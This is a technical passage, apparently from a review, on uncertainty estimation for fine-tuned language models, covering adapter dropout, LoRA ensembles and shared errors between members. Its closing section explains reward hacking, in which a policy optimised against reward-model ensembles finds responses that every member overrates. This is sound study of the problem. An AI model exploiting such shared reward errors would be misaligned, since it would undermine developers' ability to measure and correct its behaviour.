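With masks on the rank components, the spread does depend on the input's direction. In the rank-1 example, the standard deviation is 0.67 for (1, −1) and zero for (1, 1). But these differences are a poor guide to distribution shift. Apart from weight decay, plain gradient descent changes a row of A only by adding multiples of the vectors that entered the layer during fine-tuning. Along a direction that none of those vectors contained, the row keeps its random starting value. The adapter therefore tends to respond most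 strongly to inputs that resemble its fine-tuning data, and its dropout spread tends to be largest on them too.

Dropout confined to the adapter reveals little about uncertainty because its noise is proportional to the weights. A weight near zero gets almost no noise, whether the data showed that it should be zero or contained no information about it. *BaLoRA* (2026) also perturbs the entries of A with Gaussian noise proportional to their size, and describes larger weights as carrying proportionally more uncertainty.

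Other ways of putting uncertainty in the adapter, such as a Gaussian posterior, don't have this property. In a Gaussian posterior, a weight that the data leave undetermined keeps the prior's wide spread, even if its fitted value is zero. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) computed mutual information from such a posterior and used higher values to distinguish news articles from the test inputs of three sentiment tasks, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.81. Near shift is harder to detect, but the result shows that uncertainty confined to a small adapter can help identify unfamiliar text.

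### The claim in BayesLoRA

In *BayesLoRA*, Doyle (2025) proposed adapter-only dropout as a safeguard for AI agents. An agent would accept an answer when average confidence was high and variance was low, and escalate the case when variance was high. In the abstract of the first version, from June 2025, Doyle claims to demonstrate "mathematically and empirically" that the adapters' variance grows outside the fine-tuning data.

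The paper's mathematical argument relies on a variance of p(1 − p)‖BAx‖². (The factor is p(1 − p) rather than p/(1 − p) because the derivation doesn't rescale the surviving units.) This formula is correct for masks on the adapter's output, whether one mask covers the whole output or each coordinate has its own. But the paper's algorithm masks the rank components, its derivation masks individual entries of one adapter matrix, and its experiments use PEFT, which masks the input. Masking individual entries of the second matrix, B, gives the same total variance as masking the rank components, and that total equals p(1 − p)‖BAx‖² for every input only when the columns of B that are in use are orthogonal. Input masks follow a different formula.

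Doyle argues that the variance grows outside the fine-tuning data because the adapter responds most strongly along the directions that fine-tuning emphasised. For inputs near the fine-tuning data, the component along these directions "remains bounded, keeping variance small", while an unfamiliar input may have a large component and so a large variance. The claim about the adapter's response is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the variance is smaller for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. A bounded component need not be small, and the paper's bound, the square of BA's largest singular value times ‖x‖², applies equally to both kinds of input. If fine-tuning emphasised certain directions because the fine-tuning inputs pointed along them, those inputs should produce a large ‖BAx‖².

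But the paper also proves that any input x for which BAx = 0 has zero variance, however unfamiliar it is, and Doyle calls this a fundamental limitation. BA has rank r, so in a layer of width d these inputs form a null space of d − r dimensions. The result also holds for masks on the rank components if the columns of B are independent, since Ax must then be zero. It doesn't generally hold for masks on the input. In the rank-1 example, (1, 1) is in the null space but still gets a standard deviation of 0.47, because dropping one of its two coordinates moves it out of the null space.

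A random input almost never lies exactly in the null space, but in high dimensions it usually lies close to it. Doyle estimates that the adapter's effective coverage of random directions is roughly r/d, the average share of a random vector's squared length that falls within the r directions the adapter responds to. This is 0.2 per cent for a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096, and about 8 per cent for the adapters in Doyle's experiments, which have a rank of 64 on a model whose main width is 768.

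The r/d estimate is rough because the vectors inside a language model are far from random. The null-space result also applies only to a single layer. The whole model's spread would be exactly zero only if the input fell in the null space at every adapted layer, so in practice the spread is more likely to be small than zero. Doyle's discussion overstates the limitation when it gives zero variance to any input outside the adapter's range. Lying outside the space spanned by the r directions is not enough for zero variance, because the input must be at right angles to all of them.

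### The experiments in BayesLoRA

Doyle tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training data were part of a 10 per cent sample of SST-2, a standard set of review sentences. The adapters had a dropout rate of 0.15, and each test sentence went through the model 20 times. The main test of unfamiliar input consists of five sentences. In this table, the last column is a rough conversion of each variance back to the logit, obtained by dividing the standard deviation of the probability P by P(1 − P):

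| Sentence | Mean probability of "positive" | Variance | Approximate standard deviation of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This movie was fantastic!" | 0.979 | 0.00000 | under 0.11 |
| "The plot was hard to follow." | 0.031 | 0.00000 | under 0.08 |
| "I've seen better films" | 0.839 | 0.00038 | 0.14 |
| "The quarterly earnings exceeded expectations." | 0.215 | 0.00124 | 0.21 |
| "florgle wumpus theory extrapolates" | 0.231 | 0.00032 | 0.10 |

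According to Doyle, the pattern confirms the claim because the two familiar sentences have no measurable variance and the other three do. But the familiar sentences were in the fine-tuning data, so the comparison is partly between sentences the model was trained on and new ones. Most of the contrast also comes from converting logits to probabilities. The same logit spread produces about 75 times as much variance at a probability of 0.231 as at 0.979. The nonsense sentence has a logit spread of about 0.10, and the sentence about the fantastic movie could have the same spread and still show a variance of 0.00000.

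A single pass without dropout would probably have identified the same three sentences. The mean probability of the preferred answer is 0.98 and 0.97 for the two familiar sentences, and between 0.77 and 0.84 for the others. The nonsense sentence has the lowest mean probability of the five, but its variance is lower than that of "I've seen better films", an ordinary remark.

The sentence about earnings is the best evidence for the method, because its logit spread is twice that of the nonsense and nearly twice that of the familiar sentences, or more. It is also a reason for caution, because most readers would call the sentence positive, while the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.785. The standard deviation of that probability is only 0.035, so nearly all the passes will agree on the wrong answer.

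The other test used the held-out film reviews. Doyle sorted them into ten groups by variance and found that the error rate rose from group to group. The Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) was 0.376, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵, which rules out chance but doesn't make the correlation strong. The reviews come from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the test shows that variance helps to predict errors on familiar material, but not that it rises on unfamiliar material. The paper also doesn't compare variance with the ordinary confidence of a single pass, which tends to be low where a classifier makes errors too. Doyle reports an ECE of effectively zero as a match between variances and error rates, but ECE doesn't apply to variances because they are not confidences.

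### The retitled version

The paper later gained three more authors and a new title, *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference). This version uses the name BayesLoRA for a different method. According to its abstract, the method learns how many rank components each adapter needs and improves calibration. The claim that variance grows outside the fine-tuning data no longer appears in the abstract or conclusion. Hugging Face's paper index still shows *BayesLoRA* (2025) with the old title and abstract, so readers may find the earlier claim without the revision.

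The "symmetry" in the title is a problem for masks on rank components. For any invertible r by r matrix R, the matrices BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so the adapter computes the same function. Its rank components are different, however. An adapter can supply a logit contribution of 1.0 as 0.5 + 0.5, and an equivalent adapter can supply it as 1.0 + 0. At p = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.24 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, although the two adapters agree on every input when dropout is off. Part of the spread therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. (Input masks avoid this problem, because their variance depends only on the product BA.)

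The later method chooses the coordinates during training. Doyle and the three co-authors replace the dropout masks with Gaussian noise, and give each rank component i a learned noise level αᵢ. Training removes components whose noise is too large relative to their weights. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, from July 2026, also acts on the rank components, but with random masks. Apart from the scaling factor, the variance that the later BayesLoRA uses in its forward pass is

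Σᵢ αᵢ ‖bᵢ‖² · [Σⱼ xⱼ² aᵢⱼ² + (aᵢ·x)²]

The first term in the brackets comes from noise on A and resembles the formula for input masks. The second comes from noise on B and resembles the formula for rank components. The earlier null-space result no longer applies, since the first term is positive even when Ax = 0. But that term depends only on the squares of the coordinates, so the variance it adds in the null space hardly depends on direction. The variance is still zero when B is zero, and the backbone still contributes no variance.

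The experiments also changed, from the five sentences to tests of Llama 2 7B on six sets of reasoning questions. Averaging over ten noisy passes lowered NLL by 22 to 52 per cent compared with a single pass without noise, with little or no loss of accuracy according to the paper's plot for one of the six sets. The improvement is substantial, but it is in calibration on the tuning task, not in detecting unfamiliar questions. The paper's stated limitations also concern calibration, where the method still trails BloB, a variational method with a richer description of the weights.

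### When adapter-only dropout can help

The spread is informative when a shift changes how the adapter's learned components combine. Suppose two inputs both have a logit of 1.0, all of it from an adapter with eight rank components. For the first input, each component contributes 0.125. For the second, four components contribute 0.75 each and four contribute −0.5 each. The probability is 0.73 in both cases, but with masks on the components and p = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 0.02 for the first input and 0.12 for the second. The larger spread reflects a conflict between learned features, which the probability alone does not show.

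Near shift can produce conflicts of this kind. An adapter tuned on film reviews may have separate components for praise and complaint, and a sentence about company earnings could activate both. That may be why the earnings sentence had the largest spread of the five, though one example can't establish this. The adapter also has to affect the answer. It has more scope to do that on Samplawski and colleagues' logic-circuit task, where fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy, than on school science questions that the backbone could already answer.

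Dropout confined to the adapter will not detect a near shift that leaves the contributions of the adapter's components unchanged. If an adapter has mainly learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, a physics question may activate it just as a commonsense question does, and the spread of predictions will be similar for both even if the model has learned no physics.

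## Where does disagreement between fine-tuned copies come from?

Monte Carlo dropout perturbs a single trained model, whereas a deep ensemble trains several models, which can learn different things. How much these models differ depends on what varies between training runs, and much less can vary when fine-tuning than when training from scratch.

### Deep ensembles trained from scratch

The method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is short:

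1. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. Five networks is the recommended default.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffled into a different order, with a loss such as log loss whose expected value is lowest when the network reports the true probabilities.
3. Average the M sets of probabilities to get the prediction, and compute its entropy or the mutual information.

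Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Such a sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and neural networks already differ enough when trained on the same data.

Researchers trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Entropy on the letters rose much faster as they added networks than as they added dropout passes. The dropout network remained almost certain about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 with five and 18.7 with ten.

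Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why random starting weights are enough to make networks disagree. A neural network's loss has many separate low regions, or basins, and networks in different basins can fit the training data equally well while computing different functions. Fort and colleagues trained small image classifiers from different random starts and found that the final weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other and that the classifiers disagreed on many test images. Networks saved at different points of a single run gave similar predictions, as did networks made by perturbing a finished one with dropout masks or with Gaussian noise fitted to its recent weights.

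A less accurate network can disagree on more predictions, so Fort and colleagues divided the share of differing predictions by the error rate. Training from new random initializations gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the perturbation methods. The gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks.

Data order seems to matter less once training is under way. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work on runs that differ only in data order and random image changes. If these runs separate after a certain point early in training, they end in the same basin, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Fine-tuning starts from a network far past its early training, so one would expect fine-tuned copies to share a basin too, although the new task changes the loss.

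### What varies between fine-tuned copies

The members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pre-trained backbone. (A pretrain ensemble would pre-train each member separately, at a cost that few organisations could pay for a large language model.) Sharing the backbone removes the random starting weights that separate networks trained from scratch. Several other sources of randomness are left:

| What varies | Do members differ before training? | How it separates them |
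|---|---|---|
| New output layer, or head | Yes | Each member starts with different random scores |
| Adapter matrix A | No, because B is zero | Each adapter sees different random combinations of its inputs |
| Data order | No | Each example acts on weights that different examples have already changed |
| Data subset | No | Each member learns from different examples |
| Training dropout | No | Different masks alter each update |

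Fine-tuning for classification often adds a new head because the model needs one score per class. A language model that answers in words usually keeps its original output layer, so disagreement between its copies can come only from sources that leave the starting function unchanged.

Another option is to save several checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run and compare their predictions. This requires no extra training, but the checkpoints share the adapter's starting values and most of their data order. Later checkpoints have also trained for longer, so some of the disagreement reflects progress on the task. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that checkpoints will be too similar to replace separate runs. Some methods for networks trained from scratch push the weights through a region of high loss between checkpoints, so that each one lands in a new basin.

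Each fine-tuning run used to require its own full copy of the model. In their study of LoRA ensembles, Wang and colleagues report that one copy of LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, takes 25 GB on disk and about 6 seconds to load, while a LoRA adapter takes 30 MB and 0.1 seconds. Five full copies therefore need 125 GB, but one backbone with five adapters needs about 25.2 GB. This saves memory and storage, but five members still need five fine-tuning runs, and each question still needs five passes through the backbone, because the members' internal vectors differ from the first adapted layer onwards.

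### An early test of LoRA ensembles

Wang and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on two of the matrices in each attention layer of LLaMA-13b, which gave each member about 6 million trainable parameters. They trained five members for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on each of six multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, the easy and hard parts of ARC, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU. The training sets ranged from 397 to 8,741 questions.

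The LoRA ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than its average member, and it improved on a single model by far more than five passes of adapter dropout did. Wang and colleagues also tried an ensemble that tuned only the last layer, starting from its pre-trained weights. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 0.52, against 0.83 for the LoRA ensemble. Tuning one linear layer is also a convex problem, so runs from the same starting point converge towards the same solution, and averaging them changes little.

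Averaging did not eliminate overconfidence. In the comparison with last-layer tuning, the LoRA ensemble had an accuracy of 0.41 and an ECE of 0.40 on the MMLU science questions. Its NLL was 4.04, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25. Weight decay on B at 10,000 to 100,000 times the usual strength, which pulls every member back towards the pre-trained model, did stop the rise in NLL. Combining this weight decay with the ensemble gave the best NLL.

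Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of keeping the tuned models close to the pre-trained model: penalizing the KL divergence between the tuned and pre-trained predictions, and stopping after one to three epochs. When applied strongly, either method could eliminate the ensemble's gain over a single model. The penalty pushes all members towards the same predictions, and early stopping leaves them too little time to diverge. Practitioners use both methods to prevent overfitting, so the members of a carefully tuned ensemble may disagree less.

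Wang and colleagues trained ensembles that varied only the adapter's starting values or only the data order. Varying either one alone produced a gain, but data order contributed more. They tested this only on CommonsenseQA and warn that the two contributions are hard to separate.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ensembles on unfamiliar subjects, by tuning on CommonsenseQA and testing on MMLU, and by tuning on one part of MMLU and testing on others. The ensembles had better NLL and ECE than single models on the new subjects. But in some tests, the AUROC for detecting the new subject was about 0.5 or lower for every method. Accuracy on the new subjects rose during tuning, so they suspect that a model cannot detect unfamiliar questions if it can answer them. They used low confidence in the preferred answer as the sign of an unfamiliar question, so these results don't show how well mutual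 information would have done.

### Mutual information during fine-tuning

Balabanov and Linander tracked mutual information across epochs, using five adapters on Mistral-7b. Their CommonsenseQA ensemble reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 3. They treat epoch 1 as undertrained and epoch 6 as overtrained.

At epoch 3, many of the science questions that the ensemble got wrong had high predictive entropy but low mutual information, because the members spread their probability across the options in much the same way. Mutual information was about as low for science as for social science, although the ensemble was less certain about science. Anyone using mutual information alone would have concluded that the ensemble knew science about as well as social science.

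By epoch 6, mutual information on the science questions had risen, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. A measure of missing knowledge should behave this way, but the pattern appeared only after the ensemble had passed its best point. Overtraining had a similar effect on held-out CommonsenseQA questions, where the members became more confident in different answers, so the validation loss of a single member rose much faster than that of the ensemble. Disagreement depends on how far training has moved the members apart as well as on what they don't know, so a threshold chosen at one epoch may not work at another.

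The ensembles tuned on MMLU were hardly better than their individual members. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which they say caused the members to overfit before learning anything general. Wang and colleagues reported gains with training sets of about the same size, but they used a different backbone, twice as many epochs and a learning rate 40 times as high. The members in Balabanov and Linander's experiment may not have diverged enough.

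### A linear approximation of fine-tuning

An approximation shows which inputs the members should disagree on. Let f(x; θ) be one of the model's outputs, such as the score for one answer, and let θ₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight at θ₀. A step of gradient descent on training example xᵢ moves the weights by some multiple of g(xᵢ). After many steps, the total movement is a weighted sum of these gradients, Σ cᵢ g(xᵢ), where cᵢ adds up all the steps taken on example i. Substituting this sum gives

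f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = g(x) · g(xᵢ)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step on xᵢ changes the output for x. A fine-tuned member's output is therefore the pre-trained output plus a correction from each training example, weighted by the kernel.

If all members start from the same weights and share the same kernel, they can differ only in their coefficients cᵢ, which depend on data order, data subsets and training dropout. If an input has close to zero kernel overlap with every training example, the coefficients have no effect, and every member returns the pre-trained answer.

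For example, suppose the pre-trained model gives "yes" a logit of 2.0. Two members have learned from the same two examples, with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 in one member and 0.7 and 1.3 in the other. A familiar input has overlaps of 1.0 and 0.2 with the two examples, and an unfamiliar one has overlaps a hundred times smaller:

| Input | Logits of the two members | Probabilities of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
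| Familiar | 3.60 and 2.96 | 0.973 and 0.951 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.02 and 2.01 | 0.882 and 0.882 |

The members disagree more on the familiar input than on the unfamiliar one, which is the opposite of what detecting distribution shift requires. If the pre-trained model's answer to the unfamiliar question is wrong, both members give that same wrong answer with the same confidence.

Under near shift, by contrast, the gradients of the test questions overlap with those of the tuning questions. A physics question in the format of CommonsenseQA shares many gradient directions with the tuning questions, including those that make the model answer with a single letter. But all ensemble members have learned the format, so they apply nearly the same correction, and their knowledge of physics still comes from the backbone they share.

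The approximation also shows why data order is a weak source of disagreement. If copies of the linear model start from the same weights, train with squared error, and can fit every example exactly, gradient descent converges to the same function whatever the order. Language models train with log loss, under which the weights never converge if the model can fit every answer. They also stop after a few epochs, so their coefficients depend on the order. The resulting disagreement comes from incomplete training, and its size at a new input still depends on the kernel between that input and the training examples.

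### How far to trust the approximation

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a kernel of this kind describes fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It often did when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, which resembles pre-training. The paper also extends the theory to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's update instead of taking the plain gradient steps assumed above. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) computes the kernel from the gradients at the pre-trained weights and cites work in which predictions from this kernel were about as accurate as those of fine-tuned models.

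Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar disagreement, and the linear approximation gets worse as the weights move. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier work assumed fine-tuned models stay close to their starting weights but didn't measure how close the training is to linear. It proposes a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. Ordinary weight decay on a full model can move them further away, since it pulls them towards zero. For this reason, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) rejects the linear assumption for one of its own methods. Weight decay on a LoRA adapter is less of a problem, because a model whose adapter is zero is the same as the pre-trained model.

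The approximation is therefore most reliable for light tuning. It may not hold for Balabanov and Linander's overtrained ensemble, whose members became confident in different answers.

### Random heads and random adapters

*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates two effects of random starting weights in wide networks trained from scratch. The weights change the function each member starts from, and they also change the gradients and hence the kernel. These two effects influence predictions differently on familiar and unfamiliar data. In a fine-tuned model, a random head directly changes the starting function, while a random adapter can change only the gradients and kernel.

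When a head with weights v is trained on top of a frozen backbone that turns an input x into features φ(x), the output is v · φ(x), so the linear formula is exact. Like the rows of an adapter's matrix A, v keeps its random starting value along any direction absent from the training inputs' features. If part of φ(x) lies along such directions, five members with different random heads will disagree there, and the disagreement grows with the size of that part. For example, if the head's starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the unseen part of φ(x) has length 20, the members' logits have a standard deviation of 0.4 from this source alone.

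With thousands of training examples, the features vary at least slightly in almost every direction. But gradient descent changes the head slowly along directions where they vary little, so after a short run its weights in those directions are still close to their random initial values. If all ensemble members start from the same random head, they share these values and agree on predictions that no data supports.

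Weight decay can remove this disagreement, but only if it is strong. In AdamW, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues used, each step multiplies a weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. Their CommonsenseQA run took about 5,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. With the usual decay of 0.01, a random head would lose about 0.3 per cent of its starting value over such a run. With a decay of 100, the lowest of their extreme settings, it would lose practically all of it. (They applied this decay only to B, which starts at zero and has no initial disagreement to lose.)

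Random adapters have a weaker effect. When B is zero, only B has a gradient, and for one adapted layer the kernel between two inputs x and x′ is proportional to Ax · Ax′, so each member's kernel depends on its own A. If x and x′ are at right angles, the kernel is exactly zero under full fine-tuning of that layer, but only zero on average with random rank-8 adapters. Its standard deviation across members is then about 0.35 (1/√8) times the kernel of a training input with itself. LoRA members can therefore disagree a little in directions that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged.

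These random overlaps partly cancel when a model has many adapters. If the 80 adapted matrices in LLaMA-13b contributed equally and independently, the standard deviation would fall from 0.35 to about 0.04. A correction that raised a logit by 2.0 on a training question would then differ between members by about 0.08 on an input orthogonal to that question.

### Testing each source separately

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which aimed to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, varied the random head, the data order and the data subset one at a time. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, so measuring agreement requires no labels. When many models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often fall on a straight line after a standard transformation.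 In a sufficiently diverse ensemble, the agreement rates between pairs of models fall on the same line, so the agreement line can be used in place of the unknown accuracy line.

This only works if agreement drops in step with accuracy under shift. It therefore tests whether the models disagree more where they make more mistakes, at least on average over a dataset.

The experiments covered two kinds of tuning. For images, the study trained a new head on CLIP, a model pre-trained on pictures and their captions, and kept the backbone frozen. For text, it tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, two small language models, at a very low learning rate. The table gives the average percentage error of the estimated performance on shifted data:

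| What varied | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset (10 per cent each) | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

When only the data order or subset varied, the models agreed almost as often on the shifted data as on the original data, although their accuracy had dropped. With randomly initialized heads, agreement fell roughly in line with accuracy. The linear approximation predicts this contrast, which was clearest for the image model, where the frozen backbone makes the approximation exact. Weight decay could not have interfered in the GPT-2 question-answering runs, because at the settings used, even a million steps would have removed only about two millionths of the starting head.

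The ranking was less consistent in some other tests. When only a new head was trained on GPT-2 Medium for the sentence task, different data subsets gave an error of 5.3 per cent, slightly lower than the 5.9 per cent for random heads. In image classifiers trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any of the three sources was enough.

Models with different backbones also met the condition on language tasks, without any special effort to make them diverse. With random heads and several backbones, the estimate for the Reddit questions was off by 3.6 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for the best confidence-based method. But the method could fail badly when the agreement rates did not form a clear line. For ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, its error was 50 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a confidence-based method.

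### Why the two studies rank the sources differently

Wang and colleagues found that data order mattered more than initialisation, and the agreement study found the reverse. The main reason seems to be that they varied the starting values of different parameters. Wang and colleagues varied A while B was zero, so all their members started from the same function. The agreement study varied a head, which gave each member a different starting function.

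An experiment in the agreement study's appendix supports this explanation. It used LoRA to tune GPT-2 to write out its answers, so there was no new head, and varied the adapter's random starting values instead. All three sources of disagreement worked. For questions about Amazon reviews, the error was 13.9 per cent with random adapters and 12.1 per cent with different data orders. For Reddit posts, both errors were 6.6 per cent. Random initialisation no longer had an advantage, but data order was not clearly better either. The study itself attributes the result to the large number of tokens a model can choose from when it writes an answer, which gives the models more ways to differ.

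The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured how much an ensemble improved accuracy and calibration on held-out questions from the dataset it was tuned on. Varying the data order can help there, because differences in the coefficients have the most effect where the kernel overlap is large. The agreement study used shifted data, where a random head can preserve disagreement that data order doesn't create.

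The amount of training also differed. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for 20 epochs, while the agreement study's question-answering models used rates below 0.000001 when all their weights were tuned. The LoRA experiment in the appendix used 0.0001, so its result could come from the higher learning rate as much as from the missing head. Neither study ran the experiment needed to separate these explanations, which would vary the head, the adapter and the data order on one model at one learning rate, and then measure mutual information on questions under near shift.

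## When do all members make the same mistake?

Random heads preserve disagreement only on inputs whose features vary in ways that the fine-tuning data hardly do, and an unfamiliar input may not have such features. In the extreme case, the backbone gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, so no set of heads can distinguish them.

### Inputs with the same features

Let φ(x) be the features that a frozen backbone computes from an input x, and let hₘ be the head of member m, so that the member's output is hₘ(φ(x)). If φ(x) = φ(x′), then hₘ(φ(x)) = hₘ(φ(x′)) for every m. The members' average, their entropies and their mutual information are therefore the same for both inputs. This is true for any head architecture, seed, training set or number of heads. The same applies to dropout before the last layer.

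A physics question with the same features as a familiar commonsense question therefore gets the same answers from the heads, and no more disagreement.

Two real texts x and x′ probably rarely have identical feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), but nearly identical vectors have almost the same effect. For linear heads, the standard deviation of the members' logits differs between x and x′ by at most s‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, where s is the largest standard deviation of the heads' weights along any direction. This follows because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. If s is 0.02 and the feature vectors are 2 apart, the difference is at most 0.04.

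LoRA adapters weaken the argument because each member then computes its own features. Let δₘ(x) be the change that member m's adapters make to the features of x. With a linear head vₘ, the member's outputs on two inputs that collide in the backbone differ by

vₘ · (δₘ(x) − δₘ(x′))

This need not be zero, because the two texts have different tokens, so the adapters in the early layers receive different vectors. After light tuning, however, δₘ is small and the outputs stay close. Longer tuning can separate inputs that the backbone merged, but only separations that help on the tuning questions reduce the loss. If those questions all concern everyday matters, separating physics from common sense does not reduce the loss, and any such separation is a by-product of training.

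### The chance that every member errs

Models that share a backbone can also make the same errors when the features don't collide. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study models that are each accurate but may all fail on the same person, such as a loan applicant whom every bank rejects. An appendix applies their framework to models with a common backbone.

Fix one input with two possible answers, and let q be the probability that a fine-tuned member gets it wrong. This probability depends on the backbone. If the fine-tuning runs are independent once the backbone is fixed, all k members err with probability qᵏ. Averaged over the backbones that pre-training might have produced, this is E[qᵏ]. If each member had its own independently trained backbone, the probability would be (E[q])ᵏ. Because qᵏ is a convex function of q, Jensen's inequality gives

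E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ

The two sides are equal when every backbone has the same error rate, so the extra risk comes from differences between backbones. Here are three cases with five members, all with a mean error of 0.1:

| Error rate q across possible backbones | All five err, independent backbones | All five err, shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every backbone | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 for one in five, 0 for the rest | 0.00001 | 0.00625 |
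| 1 for one in ten, 0 for the rest | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

If one backbone in five has an error rate of 0.5 and the others make no errors, sharing a backbone makes it 625 times as likely that all five members are wrong. Disagreement would still be a useful warning, because five members tuned from the weak backbone give a split vote 15 times out of 16. If instead one backbone in ten has an error rate of 1, all its members are always wrong, so they never disagree. The inequality does not show how often this happens. Estimating that would require measuring the spread of q, which takes many pre-training runs.

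The members of a fine-tune ensemble usually share their tuning data as well, and the same inequality applies when both the backbone and the data are fixed. Cohen and colleagues prove that missing data can make joint errors unavoidable. In their construction, one point in a large domain has the answer "yes" and all the others have "no". A training sample that misses the special point contains only "no" answers, so it doesn't show which unseen point is the "yes". Each member can guess "yes" on only a few points without becoming inaccurate. A limited number of members therefore can't cover all the unseen points, and at least half the time they all miss the special one.

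They interpret the special point as a rare group of qualified people. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a sample of n examples misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In Wang and colleagues' study of LoRA ensembles, the smallest training set had 397 questions and the largest had 8,741. Samples of those sizes would miss a type of question that makes up one in a thousand with probabilities 0.67 and 0.0002, respectively. A foundation model may have learned about the missing type in pre-training, which the construction doesn't allow for.

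Cohen and colleagues also prove a favourable result for cases where a training run's answer to a given input depends mainly on its seed and hardly at all on which training sample it received. If a single run errs with probability q below one half, then on a typical training sample the chance that k runs with fresh seeds all err is at most about (2q)ᵏ. For q = 0.1 and five members, this bound is about 0.0003. Rerunning fine-tuning therefore protects well against errors that come from the seed, but it generally can't correct errors that come from gaps in what the backbone has learned.

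### How optimisation finds shared errors

Much of the experimental evidence on shared errors comes from reward models. A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to score responses the way people would. The usual training data are pairs of responses to a prompt x, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The model gives each response a score r, and the probability that it assigns to a preference for y₂ over y₁ is

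1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Developers then use the scores to improve a second language model, the policy, which writes the responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights so that its responses score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy usually limits how much the policy changes.

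Both procedures cause distribution shift. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of responses, but it now scores responses that were selected for a high score or produced by a model trained to get one. Some of these score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising but the quality doesn't.

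An ensemble makes one member's errors harder to exploit. If one of five reward models overrates a response by 3 points, the average score rises by only 0.6, but if all five do, it rises by 3. Searching for a high average score therefore favours responses that all the members overrate, and the members agree on those responses.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose member j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members, each uⱼ belongs to one member, and all of them are independent. Then

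Variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The shared error c adds to the ensemble's error but not to the disagreement. Adding members reduces the effect of u, each member's individual error, but does not reduce c.

In best-of-K sampling, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, if the errors are no more heavy-tailed than a Gaussian. For Gaussian errors, v is the variance of the error averaged across the reward models. If the shared error c has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each model's own error u has a standard deviation of 1, the bound with 64 responses is 3.2 for one reward model, 1.9 for five and 1.4 for infinitely many. With 4,096 responses, the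 bound for infinitely many models rises to 2.0, all of it from shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover c from the scores alone. If the true quality of each response were higher by some amount h, and every member's error were lower by the same h, the scores would not change. Measuring shared error, like measuring the bias term that Alamri and colleagues derived, therefore requires some outside knowledge of the truth.

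*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a theorem more favourable to ensembles. It derives how fast an average of reward models converges when each model is a random draw, for instance from separate training runs. The paper presents this as the reason ensembles mitigate reward hacking. But the average converges to the mean of the distribution the models are drawn from, so any error common to all the runs remains.

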